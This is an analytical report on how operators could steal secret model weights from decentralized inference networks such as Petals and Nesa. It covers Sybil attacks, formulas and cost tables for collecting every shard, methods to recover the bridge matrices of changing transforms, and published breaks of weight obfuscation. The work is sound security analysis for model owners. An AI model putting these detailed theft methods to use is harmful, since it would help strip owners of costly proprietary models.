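The most useful change to a Petals-style design would be to stop sending activations to clients. Servers could pass activations to one another over direct encrypted links, and the network could keep the backup copies of them on other servers. The network would also have to refuse requests for single layers and for gradients, so customers would lose the kind of fine-tuning Petals offers. Encryption would hide the activations from clients and eavesdroppers but not from the neighboring operators, who have to decrypt them to use them.

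Adding random noise to the vector each server sends is unlikely to help much. The next server has to compute with the noisy vector, so an attacker who records it still has the exact input that stage used. Noise in the recorded output tends to average out over many examples, because the function with the smallest expected squared error is still the original one. Noise strong enough to make the recordings useless would probably ruin the model's answers too.

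Defenses designed for split learning have also failed to prevent copying. One trains the client's layers to send activations that are less related to the input. Erdoğan and colleagues tested it with three hidden layers, and their copies were about as accurate as the original on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gao and Zhang found that a defense of this kind had little effect on their attack, which doesn't use the activations.

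Rate limits would slow down a client. At a million tokens a day, one account would need 1,000 days to collect a billion tokens, though 100 accounts would need only ten. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the number of queries a significant challenge in model stealing. But rate limits don't affect operators on both sides of a stage, who can record other people's requests without making any of their own. Monitoring for suspicious customers would miss them for the same reason. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also notes that detecting a theft doesn't by itself prevent it, and that attackers can get around many of the defenses meant to prevent theft.

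The network could also send each request along a random route. A party running 10% of the machines on each side of a stage would then see both the input and the output of only 1% of requests. To record a billion tokens, it would have to wait for the network to process 100 billion. That wait is a real obstacle on a small network but only a minor one on a busy network. Random routing also works only if the network chooses the routes. In Petals the client chooses them, so a thief could send its own text through its own machines every time. Even with random routes, a thief who has copied all the earlier layers needs to run machines only at the stage after the missing layer, and with 10% of the machines there, it would receive 10% of the requests it sends.

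## How one operator collects many shards under many names

A thief who copies every stage has the whole model. Many designs try to prevent this by giving each participant only one stage. That works only if the network can tell when two participants are the same person or firm. Posing as many independent participants is called a Sybil attack.

### Why an open network can't count its members

The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which is about peer-to-peer systems that copy data to several machines so that no single one can destroy it, or divide work among them so that no single one can read it all. Neither protection works if the machines secretly belong to the same party.

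Douceur argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. He assumes, in the network's favor, that every message arrives within a set time, encryption works, and nobody can block anyone else's messages. But participants know each other only through messages, so two of them can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one alone couldn't do. For example, each might have to solve a hard puzzle within a time limit or store a large amount of random data.

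A party with more than the minimum resources can pass such tests several times. If the minimum is one GPU, a firm with 100 GPUs can register as 100 participants. It may not need one GPU per name, since Borzunov and colleagues ran the twelve virtual servers in their BLOOM test on three large GPUs.

The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise, an operator can pass a test under one name, drop that name, and repeatedly use the same hardware to pass under new ones. Douceur notes that a network could keep checking the stored data, which would eventually expose a party that holds many identities at once. But a thief can use one identity at a time and keep a copy of each shard.

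Letting existing members approve new ones doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, a thief with five accepted identities can admit as many more as it wants.

### Who decides which stage a machine gets

How many times the thief has to rejoin depends on how the network assigns stages. In Petals, the operator can choose which layers to serve. Early server code on Hugging Face loads exactly the range given in the start command, such as "0:18", and the package page for Petals version 1.1.1 gives an example command with the range "0:12". If a network let operators choose layers of a secret 80-layer model in the same way, an operator with room for ten layers could copy the whole model by starting the server eight times.

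Removing the option wouldn't solve the problem. Petals' default rule picks the layers where the network has the least capacity, but the rule runs on the operator's own machine, so the operator can change it. Servers also measure and announce their own speed, so a thief could announce fast servers for the layers it already has, which would make the other layers look short of capacity.

With random assignment, the operator can't choose which stages its machines get. Long and colleagues would also hide from each machine which stage it has, but that probably wouldn't slow a thief down much. All copies of a stage have the same weights, so duplicates are easy to spot. The thief could probably work out the order of the stages by comparing the activations that leave one with those that enter another.

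A network could also make each participant's chance of an assignment proportional to its stake. Extra names would then be useless, because dividing a deposit among 100 identities leaves the total chance unchanged. A party's chance of collecting shards would depend instead on how much of the total stake it controls.

The strictest option Long and colleagues mention is to let each participant hold only one stage. A thief can get around this limit by joining under more names, unless the network checks who is behind them.

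### The chance of collecting every stage

Suppose the attacker controls a fraction *p* of the machines. The model has *S* stages, the network runs *R* copies of each, and it reassigns all of them at random *T* times. Long and colleagues derive the attacker's chance of seeing every stage at least once as follows:

1. The attacker misses any one copy of a stage with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It misses all *R* copies in one round with probability (1 − *p*)^*R*.
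3. It misses that stage in all *T* rounds with probability (1 − *p*)^(*RT*).
4. It therefore gets the stage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*RT*).
5. It needs this to happen for all *S* stages:

P(*all stages*) = [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*RT*)]^*S*

The formula treats every assignment as an independent draw, which is reasonable if there are many more machines than places to fill. It also assumes that old copies remain useful, which is true during inference because the weights stay the same. Early in training, the weights change so quickly that old copies go out of date.

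Take an attacker with 0.1% of the machines and a model with 50 stages and ten copies of each:

| Rounds | Expected number of stages collected | Chance of having all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | About 1 in 9 billion |
| 200 | 43 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 49 | 40% |
| 850 | Almost exactly 50 | 99% |

Long and colleagues also estimate that the attack succeeds after about 1/(*pR*) rounds. In this example, that is 100 rounds, but the attacker's actual chance of success by then is still only about 1 in 9 billion. The estimate comes from simplifying the formula to (*pRT*)^*S*, which is accurate only when *pRT* is much smaller than 1. After 1/(*pR*) rounds, the attacker has received each stage once on average, but because the draws are random, it has several copies of some stages and none of others.

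Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the task of completing a set of coupons when each packet contains a random one. Solving the exact formula for *T* gives a better rule (this is arithmetic, not a figure from the paper):

*T* ≈ (ln *S* + *k*) / (*pR*)

Here *k* is about 0.4 for an even chance of success and 4.6 for a 99% chance. With 50 stages, the attacker needs about 430 rounds for an even chance and 850 for a 99% chance, roughly four and nine times the shorthand estimate. Even with this correction, an unprotected network is still vulnerable, because a popular model could stay in service for far more rounds than that.

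A machine that gets a random stage each time needs 225 assignments on average to collect all 50, and 114 of those go to collecting the last five. A thief could stop at 45 stages, after an average of 111 assignments, and try to rebuild the rest by retraining, or by copying them from the activations around them.

The time needed also depends on the size of the network. Long and colleagues expect *p* to be between 0.00001 and 0.01, *R* between about 3 and 100, and *S* between about 10 and 100. With the values in those ranges that most favor the attacker, the attacker would have a 99% chance of collecting every shard within seven rounds. Reaching the same chance with the least favorable values would take about 307,000 rounds, or 35 years at one round per hour.

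### What a full collection would cost

To estimate the attack's cost in the 50-stage example, suppose 1,000 machines compete for the network's 500 places and the attacker rents one of them. The attacker then controls 0.1% of the machines and serves a stage about half the time. The GPU costs $2 an hour, as in the earlier retraining estimate, and each round lasts an hour.

An hour should be long enough to copy a stage. Even in a trillion-parameter model, a stage would be 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. It would fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU, and downloading it over a 100-megabit connection would take 53 minutes.

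Renting the machine for 850 hours costs $1,700, and the average collection takes 450 hours and costs $900. The earlier estimate for training the Llama-sized model was $8.8 million, so spending $1,700 would give the attacker a 99% chance of getting the complete model for about 0.02% of its training cost. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the share would be less than 0.001%.

Ten rented machines would copy the weights about ten times as fast as one, for about the same total rent. The attacker might even profit, because the network would pay it the usual rate for the work its machines do while it copies the weights.

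If the network sent out weights before testing the hardware, the attacker wouldn't even need a GPU. The attacker could claim to have one, download the stage, and disconnect before the first request arrived. A network should therefore test a machine before sending it any weights.

### False and concentrated operators on real networks

In 2024, io.net, which rents out GPUs registered by independent suppliers, reported that people had registered GPUs that didn't exist. They were apparently trying to collect rewards, not steal a model, and a machine without a GPU couldn't have served a stage for long. But the case shows that people will create fake machines in large numbers when a network pays for them.

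Concentration is a different problem, because one party can hold a large share without lying. Studies of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work in its own token, have found that a small fraction of accounts holds much of the stake. Since one party can have several accounts, the true concentration could be higher.

A large holder would collect stages quickly on a network that assigned them by stake. With 20% of the stake in the 50-stage example, it would have a 0.3% chance of having collected every stage after one round and a 94% chance after three. Adding honest small operators would not prevent this unless their combined stake reduced the large holder's share.

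Apparently no one has publicly reported an operator stealing a secret model by collecting it stage by stage. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such thefts are hard, because few open networks serve models whose weights are secret, and a careful thief would leave little trace.

### Making each new name expensive

A refundable deposit adds very little to the thief's costs. Suppose the network requires a $10,000 deposit from each participant and returns it when the machine leaves. The thief can reuse the same money for one name after another. At 5% interest, tying it up for 450 hours costs about $26.

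The deposit is a bigger obstacle if the network keeps it for three weeks after the machine leaves. A thief who needs 225 assignments might then have up to $2.25 million tied up at once. The interest on that sum would still be only about $6,500, but the thief would also lose money if the token's price fell.

A network could ask each machine for a report signed by its processor and always give the same chip the same stage. This would stop someone who owns only a few machines. But a thief who rents by the hour could get a different chip each time, and 225 one-hour rentals would cost $450.

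Checking legal identities goes further. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports, citing Douceur, that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but it notes that Douceur offers no method to ensure that each person or firm gets only one certificate. Indirect checks also rely on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organization that allocates them.

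If every verified person could serve only one random stage, a thief would need an average of 225 accomplices to collect all 50. With 50 accomplices, the thief could expect to get about 32 stages. Paying 225 people $200 each to use their accounts would cost $45,000, which is small compared with the cost of training. The risk that one of them would report the scheme might be a bigger deterrent. The network would also have to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one participant.

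The long assignments and first-come waiting order that Long and colleagues want would also slow a thief down. A thief who leaves and rejoins will probably get its old place back if few machines are waiting, and will probably have to wait behind others if many are. But a month-long assignment doesn't bind a thief who can leave after an hour, so the network would have to penalize early departures, which would also penalize honest volunteers whose computers break down.

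The table gives average costs for the 50-stage model under the same assumptions. The last row leaves out time spent waiting for a place.

| Assignment rule | What the thief needs | Cost | Share of $8.8 million | Share of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server chooses its stage | 50 one-hour stays | $100 | 0.001% | 0.00005% |
| Random stage, new names allowed | 225 one-hour stays, plus waiting | $900 | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
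| Random stage, one per verified person | The same, plus 225 paid accomplices | $45,900 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Random stage, minimum stay of 30 days | 225 stays of 30 days | $324,000 | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Even the highest cost in the table is well below the 10% of training cost that Long and colleagues consider sufficient. The thief's machines would also earn money during their long stays in the network. A network could combine these defenses, but the strongest combinations need someone to decide who may join, which open networks were meant to avoid.

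### Why checking the computation doesn't reveal a copy

Many decentralized networks put more effort into checking answers than checking identities. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that trusted validators could send Petals servers test requests that look like ordinary ones and ban any server that answers incorrectly.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, but a checker already has the whole answer and can run it through the model with the prompt in a single pass. Wang and colleagues say this uses about 1% of the resources needed to generate the answer. The checker then compares its activations with those the original machine reported, allowing for small rounding differences between GPUs. A smart contract compares randomly chosen values, so a checker that skips the work is likely to get caught. Machines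 also can't tell whether a task is a real request or a check.

This design addresses machines that run a model that needs less compute or return made-up results, checkers that skip their work or collude, and attempts to manipulate the scheduling or the blockchain records. Wang and colleagues don't list an operator who copies the weights as an adversary, because the system has a different purpose. It can force a thief to use a real GPU and compute correctly, but a thief who wants to stay in the network would do that anyway.

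More accurate checks wouldn't help, because keeping a copy doesn't change the activations. A zero-knowledge proof also can't show that the operator has no second copy.

Checking work by recomputing it can make it easier for an attacker to collect the shards, because the checkers need the weights too. Wang and colleagues use the same machines to run the model and to check the results. If a network doubled the number of copies of each stage for checking and drew on the same pool of machines, the attacker in the 50-stage example would have a 99% chance of collecting every stage after 425 rounds instead of 850.

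A network might try to test for deletion. Using a version of Douceur's storage test, it could tell a departing operator to fill its entire disk with new random data and then ask for samples. If the disk had no room for anything else, the operator must have overwritten the weights. But the network can't know how many disks the operator owns, and a copy on another one would survive the test. Sealed hardware could keep the operator from reading the weights, though it has the weaknesses described earlier. Without it, a network has to assume that operators keep what they receive, which is why Long and colleagues try to make old copies useless by transforming the weights.

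## Whether changing transforms keep collected shards apart

Changing the transforms makes old copies useless only if an attacker can't calculate the bridge matrices between the transforms. Long and colleagues call inference the hardest case, because the weights of a finished model never go out of date. Those weights also stay the same while the transforms change, so if an attacker records the same thing at two different times, the recordings differ only by the transforms, and the difference may reveal them.

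Long and colleagues discuss one attack of this kind and consider it impractical. Their answer doesn't cover customers who repeat their prompts, and their equations suggest two further attacks. These extensions and the calculations based on them are deductions, not published results. Apparently nobody has published a reply to the paper or an independent test of the transforms.

### Sending the same text twice

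Suppose an attacker served one stage in March and the next stage in June. In March it recorded the activations leaving the first stage, and in June the activations entering the second. If the same text passed through the network both times, then

*X*(June) = *X*(March) × *B*

Each row of *X* is one token's vector, and *B* is the bridge matrix. With enough varied tokens, the attacker can solve for *B*, just as an operator can solve for a linear layer from its inputs and outputs.

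In the earlier two-number example, the first stage initially turns the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1) into (2, 0) and (7, 1). After two morphing steps, it turns the same inputs into (−1.6, 1.2) and (−6.2, 3.4). The attacker halves the first of these new outputs to get the top row of the bridge matrix, (−0.8, 0.6). Subtracting seven times that row from the second new output gives the bottom row, (−0.6, −0.8), so the attacker recovers the whole matrix without seeing either transform.

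Long and colleagues reply that the same data is extremely unlikely to reach the network at both times. They also consider an operator who forces a match by sending the same made-up activations twice. That operator would need to run a stage at or before the boundary both times, and the network could detect the attack by comparing the operator's activations with earlier ones and with those from other copies of the stage.

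But an attacking operator can also be a customer and send the same text as often as it likes. Those checks would find nothing unusual, because the activations would be genuine. The operator could also recognize its own text in the traffic, because the recommended transforms are rotations, which don't change the length of any vector.

The cost would be small. For a model with 8,192 numbers per vector, the attacker needs at least 8,192 independent vectors, and sixteen texts of 1,024 tokens would supply up to twice that many. If each stage has ten copies and the network picks one at random, the attacker has to send each text about ten times before it reaches the right machine. For 50 stages, that comes to 8.2 million tokens, or about $8 at $1 per million tokens.

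The attacker would need to serve each stage only once, recording what enters and leaves for the same sixteen texts. It could then solve for every bridge, so collecting a usable model would be about as easy as without the transforms. Rounding would make the bridges approximate, especially if the network compresses its activations. The attacker could reduce the error by recording more text and by using the fact that each bridge must be a rotation.

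An operator may not have to send anything, because many services put a fixed set of instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's message. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system prompt produces the same activations in every request, apart from differences caused by the transforms and rounding. A 2,000-token system prompt would supply at most 2,000 of the 8,192 vectors, so the operator would need other repeated text for the rest.

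Prefix caching would reduce this supply. The server stores the attention keys and values for text it has already processed and reuses them when another request begins with the same text, so the system prompt's activations don't have to cross the boundary with every request. Morphing doesn't interfere with caching, because the entry matrix cancels the transform before the layer computes its keys and values.

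However, a machine that has just joined has no stored keys or values. If the network sends it the activations again, an attacker gets the recording it wants. The network could instead copy the keys and values from another machine. In the Llama-sized model, these come to 2,048 numbers per token in a stage's first layer, too few to solve directly for the 8,192 numbers that entered the layer. But caching wouldn't stop a customer from waiting until the network had deleted the customer's texts from the cache and then sending them again.

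### Comparing two copies of the same stage

Two copies of one stage may be enough without any activations. If *V* is the stage's exit matrix, then

*V*(June) = *V*(March) × *B*

The attacker knows both versions of *V*. In the two-number example, multiplying the inverse of the original *V* by the version after two steps gives the bridge directly:

(0.5, 0 / −0.5, 1) × (−1.6, 1.2 / −1.4, −0.2) = (−0.8, 0.6 / −0.6, −0.8)

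In the Llama-sized model, the exit matrix has 28,672 rows and 8,192 columns. The solution is unique if no column is a linear combination of the others, and this is very likely true in a trained model. The entry matrices give the bridge at the front of the stage in the same way. Rounding should matter less here than with activations because each operator keeps a high-precision copy of the weights on disk.

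The extra matrix for normalization makes the attacker's calculation even easier. Long and colleagues initialize it as a random rotation to hide the transforms folded into it. But both copies contain the same rotation, so it cancels when the attacker multiplies one copy by the inverse of the other.

Long and colleagues argue that a transformed matrix reveals nothing useful about the original, because every orthogonal transform is equally likely to have produced it. That is true of a single copy, but a second copy of the same stage removes the ambiguity. Deleting the transforms therefore adds little protection, since an operator can recalculate each one from the weights before and after a morphing step.

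This undermines the distinction between full and partial incompatibility. In the earlier example, an attacker has copies of stages 1 and 2 from March and copies of stages 2 and 3 from June. Under full incompatibility, the attacker can't combine halves of the two copies of stage 2, because that stage's skip matrices depend on both boundaries. But the two copies reveal the bridge at the boundary with stage 3. The attacker can therefore run the March copies of stages 1 and 2, multiply the result by the bridge, and pass it to the June copy of stage 3, without taking any stage apart.

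The attacker therefore needs both stages in each neighboring pair to come from about the same time, but different pairs can come from different times. Long and colleagues give this condition for partial incompatibility.

### What this does to the odds

Take an attacker with 0.1% of the machines and a model with 50 stages, ten copies of each and a morphing step every 30 seconds. After 10,000 steps, or about 3.5 days, the paper's two formulas give very different chances of success:

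- **Full incompatibility:** about 10⁻⁷².
- **Partial incompatibility:** about 99%.

The second figure depends on the formulas' assumption that the network reassigns every machine at every step. Long and colleagues advise against reassigning machines that often, and no real network could do it when a stage takes most of an hour to download.

Longer assignments slow the attack because the attacker gets fewer random draws. The table shows how long the attacker would need for a 99% chance of success. For 30-second assignments, neighboring copies may come from any three consecutive steps, as in the paper, but for longer ones they must come from the same round of assignments.

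| Attacker's share of machines | Length of each assignment | Time needed by matching neighboring stages | Time needed by repeating texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 seconds | 3.4 days | 7 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 9.8 years | 35 days |
| 1% | 1 hour | 39 days | 3.5 days |
| 1% | 30 days | 76 years | 7 years |

If the attacker had to capture all 50 stages at about the same time, its chance of success over the periods in the third column would be below 10⁻⁴⁷ in every row. Even if both attacks work, long assignments still offer real protection, but it then comes mainly from controlling who can move between stages.

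### Staying in one place

Long stays also help an attacker in one way. An operator learns each new transform at both of its boundaries, so one who keeps a stage for a month can record them all and convert its copy to match the transforms in use at any moment that month. If the attacker captures a neighboring stage at any time that month, the two copies will fit together. The two-step wait for newcomers doesn't prevent this, because the first machine never leaves.

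An attacker with two machines could use this to work through the model one stage at a time. It keeps one machine at stage 20, say, while the other leaves and rejoins until it lands on stage 21. The second machine then stays there while the first looks for stage 22. When they reach the last stage, one machine returns to stage 20 and they work back toward the first. The attacker can make the new copy of stage 20 fit the old one by comparing the two.

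With random one-hour assignments, a machine needs 50 placements on average to land on a particular stage, so the whole search takes about 2,500. If machines cost $2 an hour and get a place about half the time, as the previous section assumed, the search would take 208 days and cost $20,000. Without transforms, it would cost about $900, so the transforms make theft about 22 times as expensive. But $20,000 is still only 0.2% of the estimated $8.8 million cost of training the Llama-sized model.

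Long and colleagues expect that departing machines would usually get their old stages back when few machines are waiting, which would make the search much harder. With a minimum stay of 30 days, the search would take one machine more than 200 years, though using more machines would shorten it.

### How other disguises failed

Researchers have broken several schemes that disguise weights with secret transforms. Most are for models running on a user's device, where an enclave disguises the weights before sending them to an ordinary GPU. The enclave has enough computing power to correct only simple disguises, such as reordering the columns of a matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number.

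These changes leave the direction of each column intact. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this to attack models that a company had fine-tuned from a public one. Fine-tuning changes most directions only slightly, so the paper's attack, ArrowMatch, could match each disguised column to its public counterpart. The paper then proposed a defense, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column.

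Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak after about a year. Their attack, described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), relies on every column having received a multiple of the same vector. If that vector affected only the third number in each column, for example, an attacker who worked this out could ignore the third number and match the columns by the others. The real secret vector can point in any direction, but a standard matrix calculation can find it. The attack recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden order in six tests. In the three classification tests, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the originals 94.39% to 99.54% of the time.

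ArrowCloak also came with an argument that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is computationally hard. Liu and colleagues found that the argument doesn't establish this. It rewrites ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, but it would need to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

With 512 secret vectors, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the hidden order in a BERT model, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48.05% of the time, compared with 95.53% with 64 vectors. Using more vectors also makes more work for the enclave.

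A second attack from 2026 is closer to the problem with morphing because it exploits changing keys. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied schemes that repeatedly disguise the same weights with new secrets. Each refresh is meant to stop an attacker from accumulating information, but it also provides another view of the same matrix. Their attack, Collapse, lines up at least four views and removes the parts that changed.

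To line up two views, the attacker takes a group of columns from each and counts how many of the combined columns are linearly independent. With 32 columns from each view and masks built from two secret vectors, the count is 36 when both groups come from the same original columns. Each column that doesn't match adds one. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then works out which column corresponds to which.

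Neither attack works directly on the transforms that Long and colleagues use. A random rotation mixes all the numbers in a vector and has no simple structure to remove. Undoing it in an enclave would take about as much computation as the original multiplication. With morphing, the operators' own GPUs do that work, using weights that already contain the inverse and the extra matrices for normalization and skip paths. But if the network served a fine-tuned version of a public model, an attacker could need only one copy of each stage. The attacker could use orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method, to look for the rotation that brings each disguised matrix closest to the public one.

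Shuffled activations, which Li and colleagues used to recover weights, can also reveal prompts. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) notes that designers of systems that shuffle activations have relied on the extremely large number of possible orders for security. *CENTAUR* (2024), which describes one such system, says that nobody had yet compromised shuffled activations from a transformer.

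A year later, in *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from the activations of several language models with public weights. Their attack still worked against various kinds of shuffling and added noise. According to Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, the attack applies to the kind of setting used by PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, and the researchers also extended it to versions of STIP and Centaur with secret weights.

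These breaks show that resisting known attacks, or having many possible keys, is weak evidence that a disguise is secure, though they don't mean that every disguise will fail.

### Possible repairs

A network could put random words at the start of every request so that repeated text never produces exactly the same activations. This probably wouldn't stop the attacker, because a token's activation depends much more on the token itself than on distant earlier words. The attacker could treat the differences as noise and use more text. The random words would also prevent most prefix caching.

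Operators could also shuffle the neurons inside each feed-forward block at every morphing step, which doesn't change the model's output. Two copies of a stage would then no longer line up column by column. But rotations preserve the length of every column in the entry matrix, so an attacker could match the columns by length and undo the shuffle. Shuffling neurons also doesn't hide the extra normalization matrix, so the operators would have to drop it, which they can do because rotations don't need it.

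The network could also use different transforms for each of the ten parallel copies of the model. Neighboring stages would then fit only if they came from the same copy, which would make matching pairs about ten times as rare but wouldn't stop an attacker who repeats texts. The network could replace a failed machine with one from another copy only if it also supplied the right bridge matrix.

Small, continual changes to the underlying weights would make all these equations approximate, but an attacker could still find a close solution. Larger changes could alter the model's answers.

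A stronger fix would keep both the weights and the transforms inside sealed hardware, but then most of the security would come from the hardware. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that, on users' devices, existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the enclave so often, while the fast ones are insecure. Zhou and colleagues propose two new kinds of disguise that mix rows and columns more thoroughly. On average, these reduced the Collapse attack's accuracy to that of an attacker who can only query the model. Zhou and colleagues tested the disguises only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new defense, and don't claim that the disguises are secure in general.

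### A test that could settle it

Anyone with a GPU and an open model could test the attacks on the transforms. Llama 3.2 1B would be a good choice, since Long and colleagues used it for their own retraining attack. The researchers would divide its 16 layers into eight stages, apply 10,000 morphing steps without changing the underlying model, and save copies of the stages at different times. They would then try to reassemble the model in three ways:

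1. using one copy of each stage and activations from repeated texts;
2. using two copies of each stage, with only neighboring pairs from the same time;
3. using copies from overlapping stays, with the transforms recorded along the way.

The main result would be the perplexity of each reassembled model before any retraining. Long and colleagues give 0.5 points of perplexity as an example tolerance for calling two models equivalent. If a reassembled model came within that tolerance, the excludability ratio for inference would be close to zero, not the 0.6 they measured for retraining. If it didn't, the researchers could measure how much retraining would close the gap.

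The test should include 16-bit weights and compressed activations, because rounding is the most likely reason the calculations would fail. It should also vary the amount of repeated text and repeat the second attack with shuffled neurons and slightly changed weights. A GPU can solve for a bridge with 2,048 rows and columns in seconds at most, so applying the 10,000 transforms would take most of the computing.

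## What decentralized networks promise and what their nodes hold

Projects that run models on strangers' machines often advertise privacy without making clear whether they mean prompts or weights. A model owner needs to know what the project promises about weights, how it divides the model, where the weights are readable, what stops an operator from copying them, and whether anyone outside the project has tested the protection.

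Nesa and Pluralis make the most ambitious claims about weights. Nesa is building a blockchain network for running AI models and has described several methods since 2024. Most of these methods protect prompts, even where Nesa's general statements also mention models.

### Nesa's promises to model owners

In the introduction to its documentation, Nesa promises that models remain confidential and that no node sees the full input or the full model. On its website, Nesa goes further and tells owners of private models, "No one else can see or use your model." In an undated and apparently older introduction, Nesa says that the network queries models while keeping their parameters secret. Nesa accepts proprietary models as well as open ones, so some customers may rely on these promises.

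The detailed explanations are mostly about users' data. Nesa's *Why Privacy Matters in Decentralized AI* acknowledges that model owners often want to keep their weights secret. But its table comparing homomorphic encryption, enclaves and other methods has columns for protecting the input, verifying the result and handling large models, and none for protecting the weights. Nesa's *Why Decentralized AI Has Not Worked (Yet)* lists the full input, the intermediate activations and the final output as things that no node ever sees, but doesn't list the weights.

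### The layers on a Nesa node

*Model Agnostic Hybrid Sharding For Heterogeneous Distributed Inference* (Angione, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nesa splits a model. People who work for Nesa wrote this paper and Nesa's other papers. Nesa normally uses pipeline splitting, as Petals does, so each node runs one block of the model or several consecutive ones. The network searches for a chain of nodes that together cover every layer.

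Nesa's *Blockchain-based Sequential Neural Sharding (BSNS)* gives an example in which one node, the orchestrator, assigns groups of consecutive layers from an 80-layer model to the other nodes. If eight nodes took ten layers each, each would hold about an eighth of the model. Unless Nesa adds some other protection, those layers are ordinary weights that the node's operator can copy.

The promise that no node sees the full model is true of a single assignment, but one machine can receive several parts over time because the network regularly moves layers to nodes with lower delays, better hardware or higher recent throughput. If the moves were random, an operator would need about 22 assignments on average to receive all eight parts.

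The orchestrator moves layers based on each node's memory, computing power and connection delay, as well as where it has placed the neighboring layers. Angione and colleagues also include geographical distance. A thief who rented many fast machines in one data center would score well on all of these measures, so the network could give that thief most of a model because this arrangement runs faster.

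*Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that several nodes run the same part of the model and compare their outputs. As with VeriLLM, this check puts more copies of the weights on the network.

Other Nesa pages suggest that operators receive the entire model. On its technology page, Nesa says that miners, its word for operators, download containers and run them locally on enclave hardware that Nesa provides. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and Nesa's include the model's weights. Nesa's *AI Models* similarly describes an "AI kernel" that holds everything a node needs to download and run a model. This conflicts with the promise that each node sees only a small piece, unless the enclave counts as hiding the model from the operator.

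Nesa also lets paying "Pro" users upload their own models as containers or code repositories, and each user can have up to five such models at a time. It lists encryption as an optional setting for each model, so an owner can put a proprietary model on the network without encrypting it.

### Split learning and proofs protect other things

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed split learning for everyday requests. In their example, the user runs layers 1 to *k* of a 32-layer Llama 2 and the server runs the rest. Nesa's *Implementation* still credits this method with keeping user data confidential.

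Split learning doesn't protect the weights and can expose more of them, because every customer has to receive the first *k* layers to run them. In the SOLID experiments, hiding a model's first two layers made the model much harder to rebuild than hiding its last layer. With split learning and *k* = 2, every customer would have those first two layers. The operators wouldn't have them, but an operator could get them by becoming a customer.

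For more sensitive requests, Zhang and colleagues proposed a zero-knowledge proof that each node has run its part of the model correctly. The proof hides the weights only from whoever checks it. That suits their setting, where each node owns a model or part of one, but it doesn't protect weights that an owner places on someone else's node.

### A disguised model that still works

Nesa's more ambitious methods disguise the model so that it can calculate with disguised inputs. Zhang and colleagues called their 2024 version Sequential Vector Encryption. Take a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *A* and then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. In a simplified notation, the layer receives *Sx* instead of *x*, where *S* is a secret matrix. The operator holds two disguised matrices:

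*C* = *TAS*⁻¹ and *G* = *UT*⁻¹

The layer's output is then:

*G* × ReLU(*C* × *Sx*) = *UT*⁻¹ × ReLU(*TAx*) = *U* × ReLU(*Ax*)

This is the correct output, disguised by *U* for the next layer. The method works because *T* only reorders the numbers and multiplies them by positive amounts, so applying *T* before or after ReLU gives the same result. For example, suppose *T* turns (3, −2) into (−20, 15). ReLU then gives (0, 15). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which *T* also turns into (0, 15).

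The method hides activations that someone could otherwise interpret, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it particularly for systems built on open models, whose activations anyone can study. The operator never needs *A*, because *C* and *G* serve the same function. An operator who copies all the disguised layers has a complete model that performs the same calculation as the original.

Nesa's newer method, Equivariant Encryption, is based on the same idea. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes transforming a model once on a secure machine and then sending the transformed model to untrusted servers. For language models, the method also scrambles the token numbers. Suppose "cat" is normally number 1 and the secret numbering makes it 3. The user's program sends 3, the transformed model has the entry for "cat" in position 3, and the calculation continues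 as usual. The answer comes back in scrambled numbers, which the user's program translates into words.

A figure caption in Nesa's *Practical Approach* extends the claim to weights: "all activations, parameters, and outputs stay encrypted end to end." The page's list of advantages mentions only inputs, activations and outputs. The claim about weights is true only in the sense that the operator doesn't see the original numbers. Ordinary encrypted weights are useless without a key, but the operator's GPU runs these as they are.

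On Llama 3.1 8B, Buban and colleagues report a fidelity score of 99.999%, which measures how closely the disguised model's confidence in its first token matches the original's. A stolen copy would therefore work practically as well as the original, which makes the problem more serious.

Splitting a disguised model among operators wouldn't prevent them from collecting it. Nesa applies its transforms once, before it distributes the model, so parts copied months apart would still fit together if they came from the same disguised version. Pluralis keeps changing its transforms to prevent this.

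### What the thief still needs

A thief who has the complete disguised model lacks only the secret numbering of the tokens. The thief can get this numbering by becoming a user, because every user needs the tokenizer that translates text into these numbers.

The demonstration code in Nesa's *Run AI models end-to-end encrypted* downloads a disguised version of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, together with its tokenizer, so anyone who runs the code gets a complete working model. This exposes no secret because DistilBERT is already public, and the demonstration is meant to show that text stays private. But releasing a proprietary model this way would give it away.

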